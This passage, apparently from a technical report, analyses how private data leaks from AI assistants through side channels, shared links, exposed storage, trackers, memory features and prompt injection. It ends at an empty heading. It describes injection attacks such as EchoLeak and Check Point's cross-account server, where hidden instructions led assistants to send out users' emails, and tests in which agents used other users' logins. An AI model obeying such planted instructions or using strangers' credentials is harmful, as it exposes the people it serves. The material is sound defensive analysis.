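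### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who is not a customer of the service can also use timing to learn what a chat is about. Assistants usually stream a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or when it arrives. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record both. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that partly recovered the text of encrypted replies from packet sizes.

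In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that identifies a conversation's topic from its network traffic. They trained software to recognise the traffic produced by questions about the legality of money laundering, and tested it on 28 models. They then simulated a case where one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. For many of the models, every conversation the software flagged was about the topic, although it missed most of the conversations about it. Without reading any messages, an observer can therefore identify some people who discuss a forbidden subject.

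OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to the streamed data, which disguises the size of each piece. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also added protection. Microsoft said its change to Azure reduced the attack to a level it no longer considered a practical risk. The researchers had tested random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding fake packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. Separate prompt caches would not help, because the observer is watching Alice's own replies.

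### Evidence of real attacks

None of these studies reports an attack on a real customer. Gu and colleagues, Fahey, and Sun and colleagues tested commercial services with text from accounts they controlled. Wu and colleagues attacked servers they ran themselves, as did Sun and Xiao. The strongest result on a commercial service is the recovery of the eight-word secret, under conditions the researchers had arranged.

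Timing attacks are also harder on a busy service. Pennas and colleagues found that the timing difference between cached and uncached replies shrank on faster chips and almost disappeared under heavy load. However, Sun and Xiao's method could still detect cached text on servers where the reply's own timing no longer showed it.

The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attacker sends ordinary requests and receives ordinary replies, which gives the victim nothing to notice. Sun and Xiao argue that an attacker could also make the requests look like a legitimate batch job, such as classifying long documents. An operator can test its exposure by putting a canary in a system prompt and checking from another account whether the cache reveals it.

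## Shared links, exposed databases and outside suppliers

Much more private text has leaked without any timing attack, because outsiders could open the web address where it was stored. Users put some of it there with a share button, and engineers exposed more by leaving databases unprotected. Many assistants' web pages also send parts of conversations to analytics and advertising companies.

### What a share button does

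When Alice shares a Claude conversation, the server publishes a copy at a separate web address. She sends that address to a colleague, who can read the copy. Nolan (2026) explains in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that most competitors' share buttons work the same way, and that the link gives no access to the user's other chats.

Alice may assume that only her colleague can read the page. Whether she is right depends on which of these protections the page has:

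| Protection | How a service provides it | Who can still open the page |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to guess | It puts a long random identifier in the address | Anyone who gets hold of the address |
| Hidden from search engines | It asks search engines not to visit or list the page | Anyone who gets hold of the address |
| Restricted to named people | It makes readers log in and checks them against a list | Only the people on the list |

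Outsiders rarely find a shared chat by guessing its address. With 128-bit identifiers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible addresses. If a service had published a billion chats and someone tried a billion addresses a second, the first hit would take more than ten trillion years on average. But anyone who has the link can open the page, and people paste links into forums, emails and public documents.

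Search engines find pages mainly by following links. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists pages their crawlers should not visit, but a crawler can ignore it. Neither the file nor removing a page from search results stops a person with the address from opening the page.

Only a list of permitted readers matches what Alice intended. It is also the least convenient option, since her colleague has to log in to an account.

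### Four cases of strangers finding shared chats

In the summer of 2025, almost 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results, according to Nolan. OpenAI had added a checkbox to its share menu that let search engines list the page, so creating a link and making it searchable were separate choices. OpenAI removed the checkbox soon after the first press reports. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the checkbox had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

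xAI's Grok had no such checkbox when its shared chats turned up in search engines that August. Pressing the share button was enough to create a page that Google could list. This is the case, mentioned earlier, in which more than 370,000 conversations became public.

In July 2026, Reddit users noticed that a particular Google search returned a long list of shared Claude conversations. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* puts the number at 200 or more. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a directory of shared chats, and that the links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". The search soon stopped working, but Nolan found that many of the pages still opened for anyone with the address. Forbes had reported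 a similar problem with Claude the year before.

In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Claroc found shared conversations from Meta's Muse agent without using a search engine. To open a page, a browser first looks up the server's location in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The request contains only the hostname, the part of the address before the first single slash. Most services put the random identifier after that slash, but Meta put it in the hostname together with the conversation's title, so DNS requests included both.

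Some companies keep searchable archives of DNS requests, which KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) says exist mainly to help investigate attacks and phishing. When somebody opened a shared Muse page, its hostname could end up in such an archive. The identifiers were long enough to resist guessing, but Claroc pointed out that hostnames are not secret.

Claroc found more than 6,800 hostnames in a commercial archive and opened a few hundred of the pages. According to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats*, most were unremarkable. The others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a chief executive, and notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI lab. Muse's robots.txt file disallowed crawling of the shared pages, but this made no difference because the addresses came from DNS.

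The 6,800 is a count of addresses, so it doesn't show how many conversations were sensitive. Claroc did not contact the people involved, and some of them may have been happy for anyone to read the pages. The firm found no evidence of misuse, though it could not tell whether others had discovered the links.

Claroc reported the problem on 8 October, and Meta paused sharing while it considered changes. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that 40 pages tested afterwards no longer opened. Their addresses were still in the DNS records, and Meta can't delete records that other companies hold, so a title describing somebody's loan application remains readable.

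### Did the users publish these chats?

The model's discretion made no difference in any of these cases, so their class depends on whether the servers did what their builders intended.

| Case | How outsiders found the pages | Class of leak |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Google listed chats whose owners had ticked a box | Disclosure by design |
| Grok, 2025 | Search engines could list any shared chat | Disclosure by design |
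| Claude, 2026 | Google listed shared chats, probably after finding links to them elsewhere | Disclosure by design |
| Muse, 2026 | DNS archives contained the full hostnames | Infrastructure-level failure |

Anthropic's statement describes shared Claude chats as public web content that others may archive, so it doesn't suggest that the company meant to keep them out of Google and that its instruction to search engines failed. If that had happened, the Claude case would belong with Muse.

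Muse is the hardest case to classify. Its address format exposed the long random identifiers that were meant to keep out anyone without the link. A Meta spokesperson described the pages as open to "those with the link", and such an identifier has no other purpose. Meta's engineers chose the format, so one could say that the servers worked as built, but it undermined a protection they had intended. Putting the identifier after the slash would have kept it out of the DNS records.

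The companies' defence is that users chose to publish. This explains reasonably well who made the pages public, especially for ChatGPT, where users had to tick a second box, but it explains less well what users agreed to. Someone who sends a link to one colleague has chosen a recipient, and the recipient is one of the five factors in contextual integrity. OpenAI removed its checkbox, which suggests that even users who made an explicit choice did not always understand the result.

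### A shared page that could attack its reader

A shared link can put the person who opens it at risk, as well as the person who shares it. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter built a shared ChatGPT conversation that could read the private chats of any logged-in user who opened it.

ChatGPT's Preview feature can display small web pages written in a conversation. These pages may contain any code, so ChatGPT runs each one in an isolated frame that the browser treats as a different website. Code in the frame can't read the ChatGPT page around it, and this isolation worked.

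The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) explains how the researchers got around it. ChatGPT loaded a maths library into the main page to draw an interactive graph in the same conversation. The library accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking where they came from, and those messages could contain web page code. The isolated Preview could therefore send code to the main page, which inserted it as if it were ChatGPT's own.

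ChatGPT also limited which sites its pages could load scripts from, but the researchers got around this through an approved outside site. Their code then ran under the victim's login. In tests between separate accounts, it listed the victim's recent conversations, opened one that had never been shared, and sent part of it to the researchers' server. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), Parameter's own write-up, calls this a takeover of the victim's ChatGPT account. One version of the attack required the victim to click the Preview button, but a later version required only a visit to the page.

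Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI gave it its most serious rating. By 26 October, ChatGPT's main page rejected the messages the attack relied on. Blocking the outside site alone would have stopped this version of the attack, but an untrusted Preview could still have inserted code into the main page. According to The Hacker News, Parameter reported no use of the flaw against real users. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considered this rather low for such a serious flaw.

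This was an infrastructure failure. The stolen chats came directly from ChatGPT's servers, which could not distinguish the attacker's requests from the reader's, and no model controlled their release. Restricting shared pages to named people would not have helped, because an attacker would have named the victim as one of them.

### Storage left open to the internet

Unlike a share link, which exposes one conversation, an unprotected database can expose every conversation the operator has kept. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem.

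A larger exposure was reported in October 2026 at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in publicly accessible cloud storage. Most of the volume was images, video and audio. More than 144,000 files, or about 0.8%, were chat logs containing prompts, replies, times and the name of the model used. Some included dates of birth and home addresses. At least 26,000 compressed archives also held conversation summaries and users' attachments.

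Some of the people affected had probably never heard of 302.ai. The logs included conversations from a customer-support chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls, whose customers would have thought they were writing to the manufacturer. Their messages went from the manufacturer through 302.ai to a model provider, and the leak happened at 302.ai. Cybernews did not establish that any model provider had been breached.

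Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had taken the files. 302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted it. An outside investigator can usually see that storage is open but not who else has accessed it, so ruling out theft would depend on 302.ai's own access records.

Requiring a login doesn't protect data if anyone can create one. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes messages to other companies' models, stored its data with Firebase, a Google service for app developers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains that a faulty configuration let outsiders make themselves "authenticated" users and read the app's storage. The independent researcher who found the flaw, known as Harry, said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He analysed a sample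 of a million messages. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) adds that the database included complete chat histories and data from other apps by the same developer, Codeway.

Like the Meta AI flaw, this was a failure of authorization, but on a larger scale, because the Firebase configuration exposed the whole store.

All three are infrastructure failures, assuming nobody opened the storage on purpose. A more discreet model would not have protected 302.ai's customers, who could already choose among several of the best-known ones. Intermediaries may also mishandle prompts in less visible ways. The security company Dragos planted canaries in about two million prompts and used them to find evidence of unauthorized access by some resellers of AI services, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*.

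### How a page title reaches an advertiser

A tracker is code from an outside company that a website's operator adds to its pages, usually to count visitors or measure how well ads work. It runs in the visitor's browser and can read the page. On a shoe shop's website, a tracker might report that someone viewed a page titled "Men's Running Shoes".

Chat assistants use the same trackers, but their page titles are more revealing. After Alice's first message, the assistant typically generates a title that summarises her request, and the website uses it as the page title. When she reopens the conversation, the tracker registers a page view and sends the title to the tracker's owner.

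Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 assistants in May, including some that specialise in health, law or education. They created accounts, sent prompts, moved between conversations and searched the outgoing traffic for the text. Twenty-one assistants sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. One health assistant's tracker received a message that began "I've been feeling really anxious".

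Users' exact prompts leaked in more than one way. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, which many trackers collect automatically. ZenoChat and Writesonic used Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that records what visitors do on a page for the operator to watch later. Clarity captured the prompt from the text box before the assistant had generated a title.

The recipients could often tell whose conversation it was. For 15 of the 21 services, the same company received both conversation text and the user's email address. Many of the services hashed the address, which turns it into a string of characters that can't easily be reversed. But a company that already has the user's address can calculate the same hash and identify them. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and the user's email address in the same request.

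These results cover visits from the eastern United States by users who accepted tracking. Bekos and colleagues did not test what happens when a user refuses, or whether trackers behave differently in Europe, where the law is stricter. They also did not test phone apps.

*Tracking Conversations*, an earlier study by Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, had similar results. It tested 20 assistants with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that 17 shared some data with at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full conversation to Microsoft Clarity. In May, Bekos and colleagues found that Genspark and ChatOn sent out only titles, and that SeaArt sent out neither titles nor prompts. The services may have changed their settings between the studies, or the two teams' methods may have detected different data.

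Jazlan and colleagues also tested the private or temporary chat modes that ten of the services offered. In these modes, they found 13 pairings between an assistant and an outside company, compared with 178 in normal chats across all 20 services, and no conversation text or identifying details reached outsiders.

### What LeakyLM showed

The most disputed findings about trackers come from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, which published them in May 2026 under the name LeakyLM. *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity used trackers from companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok, and that these companies could receive chat titles, web addresses and identifiers.

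The web addresses are the most serious part. The address of Alice's conversation tells an advertiser very little if only she can open it, but if anyone with the address can, sending it to a tracker gives the tracker's owner access to the whole conversation. The researchers said that Grok and Perplexity sent out addresses that were this weakly protected. TikTok's tracker also collected the text of some Grok messages from information that the page supplied for link previews on other sites.

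ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a reply published on a personal newsletter, argues that the institute overstated its case. On its own evidence, only Grok and some Perplexity settings gave trackers a way to open conversations. For ChatGPT and Claude, the outside companies received addresses they could not open, along with titles or topics, cookies and email addresses or hashes of them. ndurner calls this a privacy concern, but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense. The researchers had themselves conceded that they had no evidence of trackers reading anyone's chats, and IMDEA Networks described the findings as preliminary.

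ndurner is right that having a link is different from reading the page, and that the four services should not be grouped together. The distinction between a title and a conversation is less convincing. A title such as "Coping with an HIV diagnosis" gives away the fact that Alice would most want to keep private, and an advertiser doesn't need to open the chat to use it. Bekos and colleagues independently found ChatGPT and Grok sending titles to trackers, which supports the institute on that point. Their list of services that leaked titles or prompts does not include Claude.

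Users have since sued OpenAI over the trackers. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss one case, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which information about her use of ChatGPT, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties" (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). If OpenAI is right, the servers sent the data by design, as the company had announced, whether or not the court accepts that the user consented.

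Other services are harder to classify because their operators may not have known what the trackers collected. Several operators told users they did not share data for targeted advertising while advertising trackers on their pages were collecting conversation titles. Jazlan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn mentioned neither Microsoft nor Clarity. If an operator wanted only visitor counts but installed a tracker that also collected titles, the website was not working as the operator intended, and this is an infrastructure failure.

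Such a leak can be quick to repair. ChatGPT and Grok had removed those trackers before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, and TheLawGPT, a legal assistant, stopped its leak by reconfiguring its tracker after the researchers wrote to it.

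## Memory, connected accounts and code sandboxes: leaks with two causes

Many assistants now remember facts about their users, read their email and run code for them. Each of these features gives the model more private data and another way to send it out. Some of the resulting leaks have a single cause, but others happen only when the model follows an instruction it should have ignored and the servers also let the data through.

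### How a memory feature works

During or after a conversation, the model or a separate program picks out facts worth keeping and saves them, usually as short sentences filed under the user's account. When the user starts a new conversation, the software selects some of these facts, often the ones closest in meaning to the new message, and adds them to the model's context.

Users decide little of what goes into an assistant's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. The sample is small, but the figures suggest that many users could not list what their assistant has saved about them.

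Suppose Alice's assistant has saved the sentence "Takes medication for epilepsy." That one fact can leak in three ways.

| What happens | Would a perfectly discreet model have stopped it? | Would faultless servers have stopped it? | Class of leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob asks about medication, and the software puts Alice's fact in his context without her name | No | Yes | Infrastructure-level failure |
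| Alice asks for a note to her landlord about a late parcel, and the model mentions her epilepsy | Yes | No | Model-level failure |
| A web page contains a hidden instruction to send out Alice's saved facts, the model obeys, and a faulty filter lets them through | Yes | Yes | Combined failure |

### When the store returns someone else's facts

Bob can receive Alice's fact if the operator keeps everyone's memories in one pool and the search program looks through all of it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with invented users that traced leaks between users to this kind of search. Any one of three measures blocked the leaks: giving each user a separate store, searching only entries with the right owner, or checking the owner of each result before adding it to the context. All three are ordinary software and work however the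 model behaves.

A check can also be too coarse. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a service that stores memories for several groups of agents within one organisation. The service could identify the agent making a request, and its rules barred low-trust agents from reading another group's memories. But if such an agent supplied a memory's ID, the service returned the memory, because the code checked only that the agent belonged to the same organisation. The Meta AI flaw also involved missing authorization, but between users rather than groups. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 further attempts on the memory service succeeded.

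### A true memory in the wrong setting

In the landlord example, the store has returned a fact about the right person, and the model has to judge whether that fact belongs in this message. Under contextual integrity, it doesn't, although the same fact would belong in a message to Alice's doctor.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of judgment in 265 invented workplace scenarios. Two labels on each fact show whether the task requires it and which colleagues may know it. An agent can complete every task without using anything inappropriate.

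The researchers gave eight models all the facts in a scenario and a strong instruction to protect privacy. On average, the models' notes included 36.8% of the facts they should have left out, counting a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. The rates ranged from 19.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 49.5% for Kimi-K2.5. Each model then made its decision from the notes, so some of these facts might not have reached the final reply.

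The models were more likely to include personal facts they should have left out when those facts seemed related to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, included only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 42.9% of those that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to something useful. For example, a colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. A memory feature is likely to produce many such cases, because it selects facts for their relevance to the new message. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single user's memory led to more of these violations as tasks accumulated.

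### Memory shared by a team

A team may want its assistant to share what it learns, so that only one person has to explain a project. In that case, a colleague's facts appearing in the context are not a sign of a fault.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives an example from a laboratory that uses OpenClaw, an agent people can reach through direct messages. One student asks the agent to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. Another student later asks who is free on Friday. According to OpenClaw's documentation, direct messages may share one session unless the operator sets up stronger isolation, so the appointment may be in the context when the agent answers the second student. If the agent mentions the appointment, this is a model-level failure under the two-question rule, because the software shared the session as documented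 and a discreet model would have said only that the student was away. The operator could still prevent such leaks more reliably by isolating the sessions.

Shared memory can also move a leak somewhere less visible. Gupta and colleagues tested teams in which each person had their own agent, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents gained a memory that was partly private and partly shared, the share of needed facts they collected rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. The agents sent each other fewer messages and instead read the shared store, which held facts that some of them should not have seen, so an audit of the messages alone would have shown an improvement.

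Sorting facts into private and public would not solve this, because people differ about what is private. In the tests for *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which draw on a survey of real people, the same kind of fact is private for one user and not for another.

### When shared memory contains passwords

A shared store can give an agent a login to someone else's account. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?* with a store of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users, retrieving the five most relevant notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the retrieved notes included another user's login. The agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek's model used one in none of 60 tasks with ordinary notes, and in three when the notes were worded as facts about the current user.

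The researchers then made the mistake easier. They removed the user's own login for one app and put another user's in its place, described as a record from "my previous sessions". All seven models they tested now used the stranger's login in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks. The chance of harm to the other user's account is a product of three probabilities:

P(account changed) = P(login in context) × P(agent uses it | in context) × P(account changed | used)

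In this test the login was always in the context. DeepSeek's model used it in 31 of 35 tasks and changed the other person's account in 10 of those, so the overall rate was 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or about 29%. The operator's storage and search software determine the first factor, whether the login is in the context. The second, whether the model uses it, depends on the model and on how the software words the note.

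This product understates the harm to confidentiality because it counts only changes, and agents that entered someone else's Gmail account mostly just read the mail. A test that checks only task completion can also miss the problem. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official check while using another person's login.

When the notes read like a diary and left out the owner's name, the models used the wrong login in 92 of 305 runs. When each note included the owner's name, they did so once. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins worked less well than naming the owner. It reduced misuse by DeepSeek's model from 31 runs to 13 and by Claude Sonnet 5 from 31 to 25.

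The result supports the earlier distinction between Bob's unlabelled tax return and one marked as his. But labelling data with a name does not replace access control. When So and colleagues labelled the stranger's login with the current user's name, misuse returned, and in some tests it was as common as with notes that had no name. In their tests, only a separate store for each user kept other people's logins out of the context altogether.

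### Contamination without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 studies showing that one user of a shared agent can deliberately affect another. In one, an attacker planted misleading records in a shared memory by asking ordinary-looking questions. In the other, one member's messages in a group workspace influenced what the agent later did for others.

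Yang and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens by accident. In one example, a user of a hospital database asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the saved definition and gives a wrong number.

With GPT-4o, such leftovers changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose definitions likely to cause errors and paired them with related tasks, so these rates don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office. The leftovers also caused wrong answers without disclosing any private text. The study still matters for confidentiality because information passed from one user's conversation into another's without either user noticing.

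A filter that rewrote each conversation before saving it reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace. On two hospital datasets, it reduced the rates only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%. The agent had saved program code along with the text, and the old definition remained in the code. A filter meant to remove private details could fail in the same way if it checks only the text.

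Labels are not always enough either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the prompt stated which user each preference came from and gave priority to the current user's, but the agents still sometimes applied another person's preferences. However, the prompt had offered those preferences as weak hints, and an agent has no legitimate use for a stranger's password.

### How prompt injection works

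In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The model may follow them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no password, because the assistant already has the user's permission to read the mailbox or open the files.

When a model obeys an attacker's instructions, its reply still goes to the user. To get the data, the attacker also needs a route out, such as a tool that sends messages, a web address that the user's browser opens automatically, or storage that someone else can read. Operators try to block these routes, so a leak through one they meant to block is a failure of both the model and the infrastructure. If the operator deliberately left the route open, the servers worked as built and the failure is model-level.

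A memory feature makes injection more dangerous because it gives the attacker older facts to steal and can preserve a hidden instruction after the conversation that introduced it has ended. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to extract private information from users' memories, make an attack persist and get around safety mechanisms.

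Connected accounts put more data at risk, and disconnecting one may not undo the exposure. Mireshghallah and Li point out that data imported through ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors is often scattered and that users must delete it by hand to remove it fully.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot obeyed

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published an attack it named EchoLeak against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The victim did not have to click on anything.

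The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the retrieval software retrieved the email as relevant and put it in the context along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put private information from the context in the web address of an image in its reply. The victim's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the address, including the private information, to a server the attacker controlled.

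Microsoft had safeguards against each stage. A detector looked for injected instructions but missed an email written as if to a human colleague. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request.

EchoLeak was a combined failure, because either the model or the servers could have stopped the leak. If the model had treated the email only as something to read, it would have kept the information out of the image address. Even with the information in it, the address would never have reached the attacker if the link filter or the list of approved sites had worked as intended.

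Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected, but it did not explain in its public advisory which part it had changed. Blocking any necessary stage of the attack would have stopped it, so the repair does not show that the model had become harder to deceive.

### The server that two ChatGPT accounts could reach

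ChatGPT runs code in containers, closed-off environments that it creates for a user's tasks. OpenAI does not let containers belonging to different accounts communicate, and gives them no direct internet access. But code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal server.

In September 2026, Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, reported that this server connected the accounts after all. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that one account's container could attach notes to the packages, and other accounts' containers could read the notes. Check Point compared the result to a shared clipboard.

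To steal data, an attacker left instructions on the internal server. The victim then had to receive a prompt or shared conversation telling ChatGPT to look there. When the victim next asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT found the instructions, followed them with the victim's permissions, and left the results on the server for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, it retrieved emails from the victim's connected Gmail account while answering the question normally. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign was a label beside the answer, which appeared in the record after ChatGPT had read the mail.

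Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", and TechRadar contrasts persuading an agent with exploiting a vulnerability. The attack needed both, so the leak was a combined failure. If the model had ignored the hidden instructions, the clipboard would have contained none of the victim's data. If the server had kept each account's notes separate, ChatGPT would have found no instructions there, and the attacker could not have read anything it left behind.

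OpenAI fixed the server side by retiring the internal server, which closed the route for every user, whatever instructions an attacker might write. However, a model that still follows hidden instructions can leak data through another gap, and Check Point had already found one. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a path from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated containers to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could send out messages and uploaded files. That leak also required both a model that followed the malicious prompt and an open path out of the container.

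medianet reports that, according to Check Point, the same internal server was the origin of a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### Confidential emails that Copilot should have skipped

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot let private emails reach the model, as in EchoLeak, but without an attacker or hidden instruction. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot from processing them, but Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway.

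Microsoft blamed "a code issue" for letting Copilot pick up items in the sent and draft folders despite their labels, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft also said in the notice, as quoted by Windows Central, that this happened even where a data protection policy was in place. The problem was first identified on 21 January, and CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft issued a configuration update to fix it.

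The quoted parts of the notice don't mention an error by the model. The model apparently summarised the emails it was given, as the user had asked. The software should have enforced the label before the model received any text, so the fault was in the infrastructure. Training the model to resist hidden instructions would have helped against EchoLeak but would not have prevented this leak.

It is less clear whether anyone's confidentiality suffered. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft called the error a "non-issue". Copilot users could already open the emails in their own sent and draft folders, so a summary shown only to them disclosed nothing new. But sent messages often include earlier replies from other people, and a company may have applied the label to keep that text away from an AI service. A user could also have pasted the summary into a document for colleagues without the label that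 would have warned them it was confidential.

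## Finding the cause when someone else's data appears

Someone who reports that an assistant revealed a stranger's data often has only a screenshot. Several causes can produce the same screenshot, and they need different fixes. An investigator can narrow down the cause with a few checks, most of which don't require access to the provider's servers.

### Where the text could have come from

Suppose Alice asks her chat assistant to draft a letter, and the reply contains the name, address and account number of a man she has never heard of. This has six likely causes.

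| Cause | What happened | Class of leak |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The model made up a plausible person | None |
| Memorization | The model repeated details from its training data | Model-level failure |
| The user's own context | The details were in Alice's files, email or saved memories | Usually none, since Alice may read them |
| Crossed delivery | A server fault brought the details from another account | Infrastructure-level failure, or combined if a label showed whose they were |
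| Stolen account | Somebody using Alice's login typed the details there | Disclosure by design |
| Public data | The assistant found the details on the web | None, since they were not private |

The investigator should first note where the text appeared. The model writes the replies, but a database supplies the list of past chats and the billing page. If a stranger's card details appear on the billing page, invention and memorization by the model are not plausible causes.

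Alice should save the exact text, the time, the model's name and any request number the service displays. She should not post the screenshot, because it may contain a real person's details.

### Five checks

| Check | A "yes" counts against | A "no" counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record real? | Invention | Memorization, crossed delivery, public data |
| Did somebody create it after the model's training data ended? | Memorization | Nothing |
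| Does it recur from a fresh account? | The user's own context, a stolen account, most crossed deliveries | Memorization and public data, but weakly |
| Does it recur when the model runs without memory and tools? | The user's own context, a web search | Memorization, but weakly |
| Do server records show it in the model's context? | Invention, memorization | The user's own context, a web search |

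The investigator can check whether the record is real by searching the web for its exact text and asking the person or organisation it names. Nobody should test a leaked password by logging in with it. The match has to be specific, because a common name in a large city will fit some real person by chance. A record that matches nobody is probably the model's invention, although it could also come from a short story that another customer wrote.

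Some reports contain no details that can be checked. In *Potential leaked user prompts in weird reasoning* (2025), a programmer describes using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a database task in November 2025. The model's reasoning suddenly included what looked like another user's questions about the phrase "it is not hard to verify that". The questions contained no name, date or account. Chat models have learned what users' messages look like and can write convincing ones, so these might have been invented.

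A member of Cursor's staff replied that the company isolates users' data, and suggested that the model had either made up the text or taken it from the programmer's own project. The programmer found no matching text in the project and could not reproduce the problem. The staff member passed the report to colleagues, but the forum closed the thread automatically without anyone posting a finding.

**Is the record newer than the training data?** Outsiders may not know exactly when training ended, but they can use the model's release date as a safe limit, because its weights cannot contain anything written later. The investigator needs the exact version, since a provider may update a model without changing its name. The record's owner should confirm when it was created, because the model may have invented the date. A record created after the release may still have come from a web search.

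**Does it recur from a fresh account?** A new account has none of Alice's files, memories or past chats. If the same record keeps appearing there, it probably comes from the model's weights or a public page. But models also invent the same names repeatedly, and a server can send one wrongly cached page to many visitors, as may have happened at Character.AI.

Failing to reproduce the record tells the investigator less than reproducing it would. If a model repeats a memorized record in 10% of attempts, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so 50 failures would be strong evidence against memorization at that rate. If the model repeats the record in only 0.1% of attempts, 50 failures are about 95% likely and provide almost no evidence against memorization. A crossed delivery may also last only minutes and end before anyone tries to reproduce it.

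Developers can often send the same prompt directly to the same model, without the assistant's saved facts, connected accounts or web search. If the private data appears repeatedly, it probably comes from the model's weights. A single appearance is weaker evidence, because direct requests also pass through shared servers, where a fault could expose another user's data.

Usually only the provider can find out what was in the model's context. Its engineers can compare the context the software assembled, the reply the model generated and the reply that reached Alice's browser. If the man's details were in the context, the engineers should look up who owned the file or memory that contained them. If the details first appeared after the model had finished, the fault is in how the reply was delivered.

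If the other person's data first appeared in the model's reply, the model probably invented or memorized it. In the Cloudflare fault, however, the model read other customers' saved results from memory, so a record of the text each customer submitted would have looked normal. Engineers therefore also need to know whose requests the same machine had recently processed.

### A worked example

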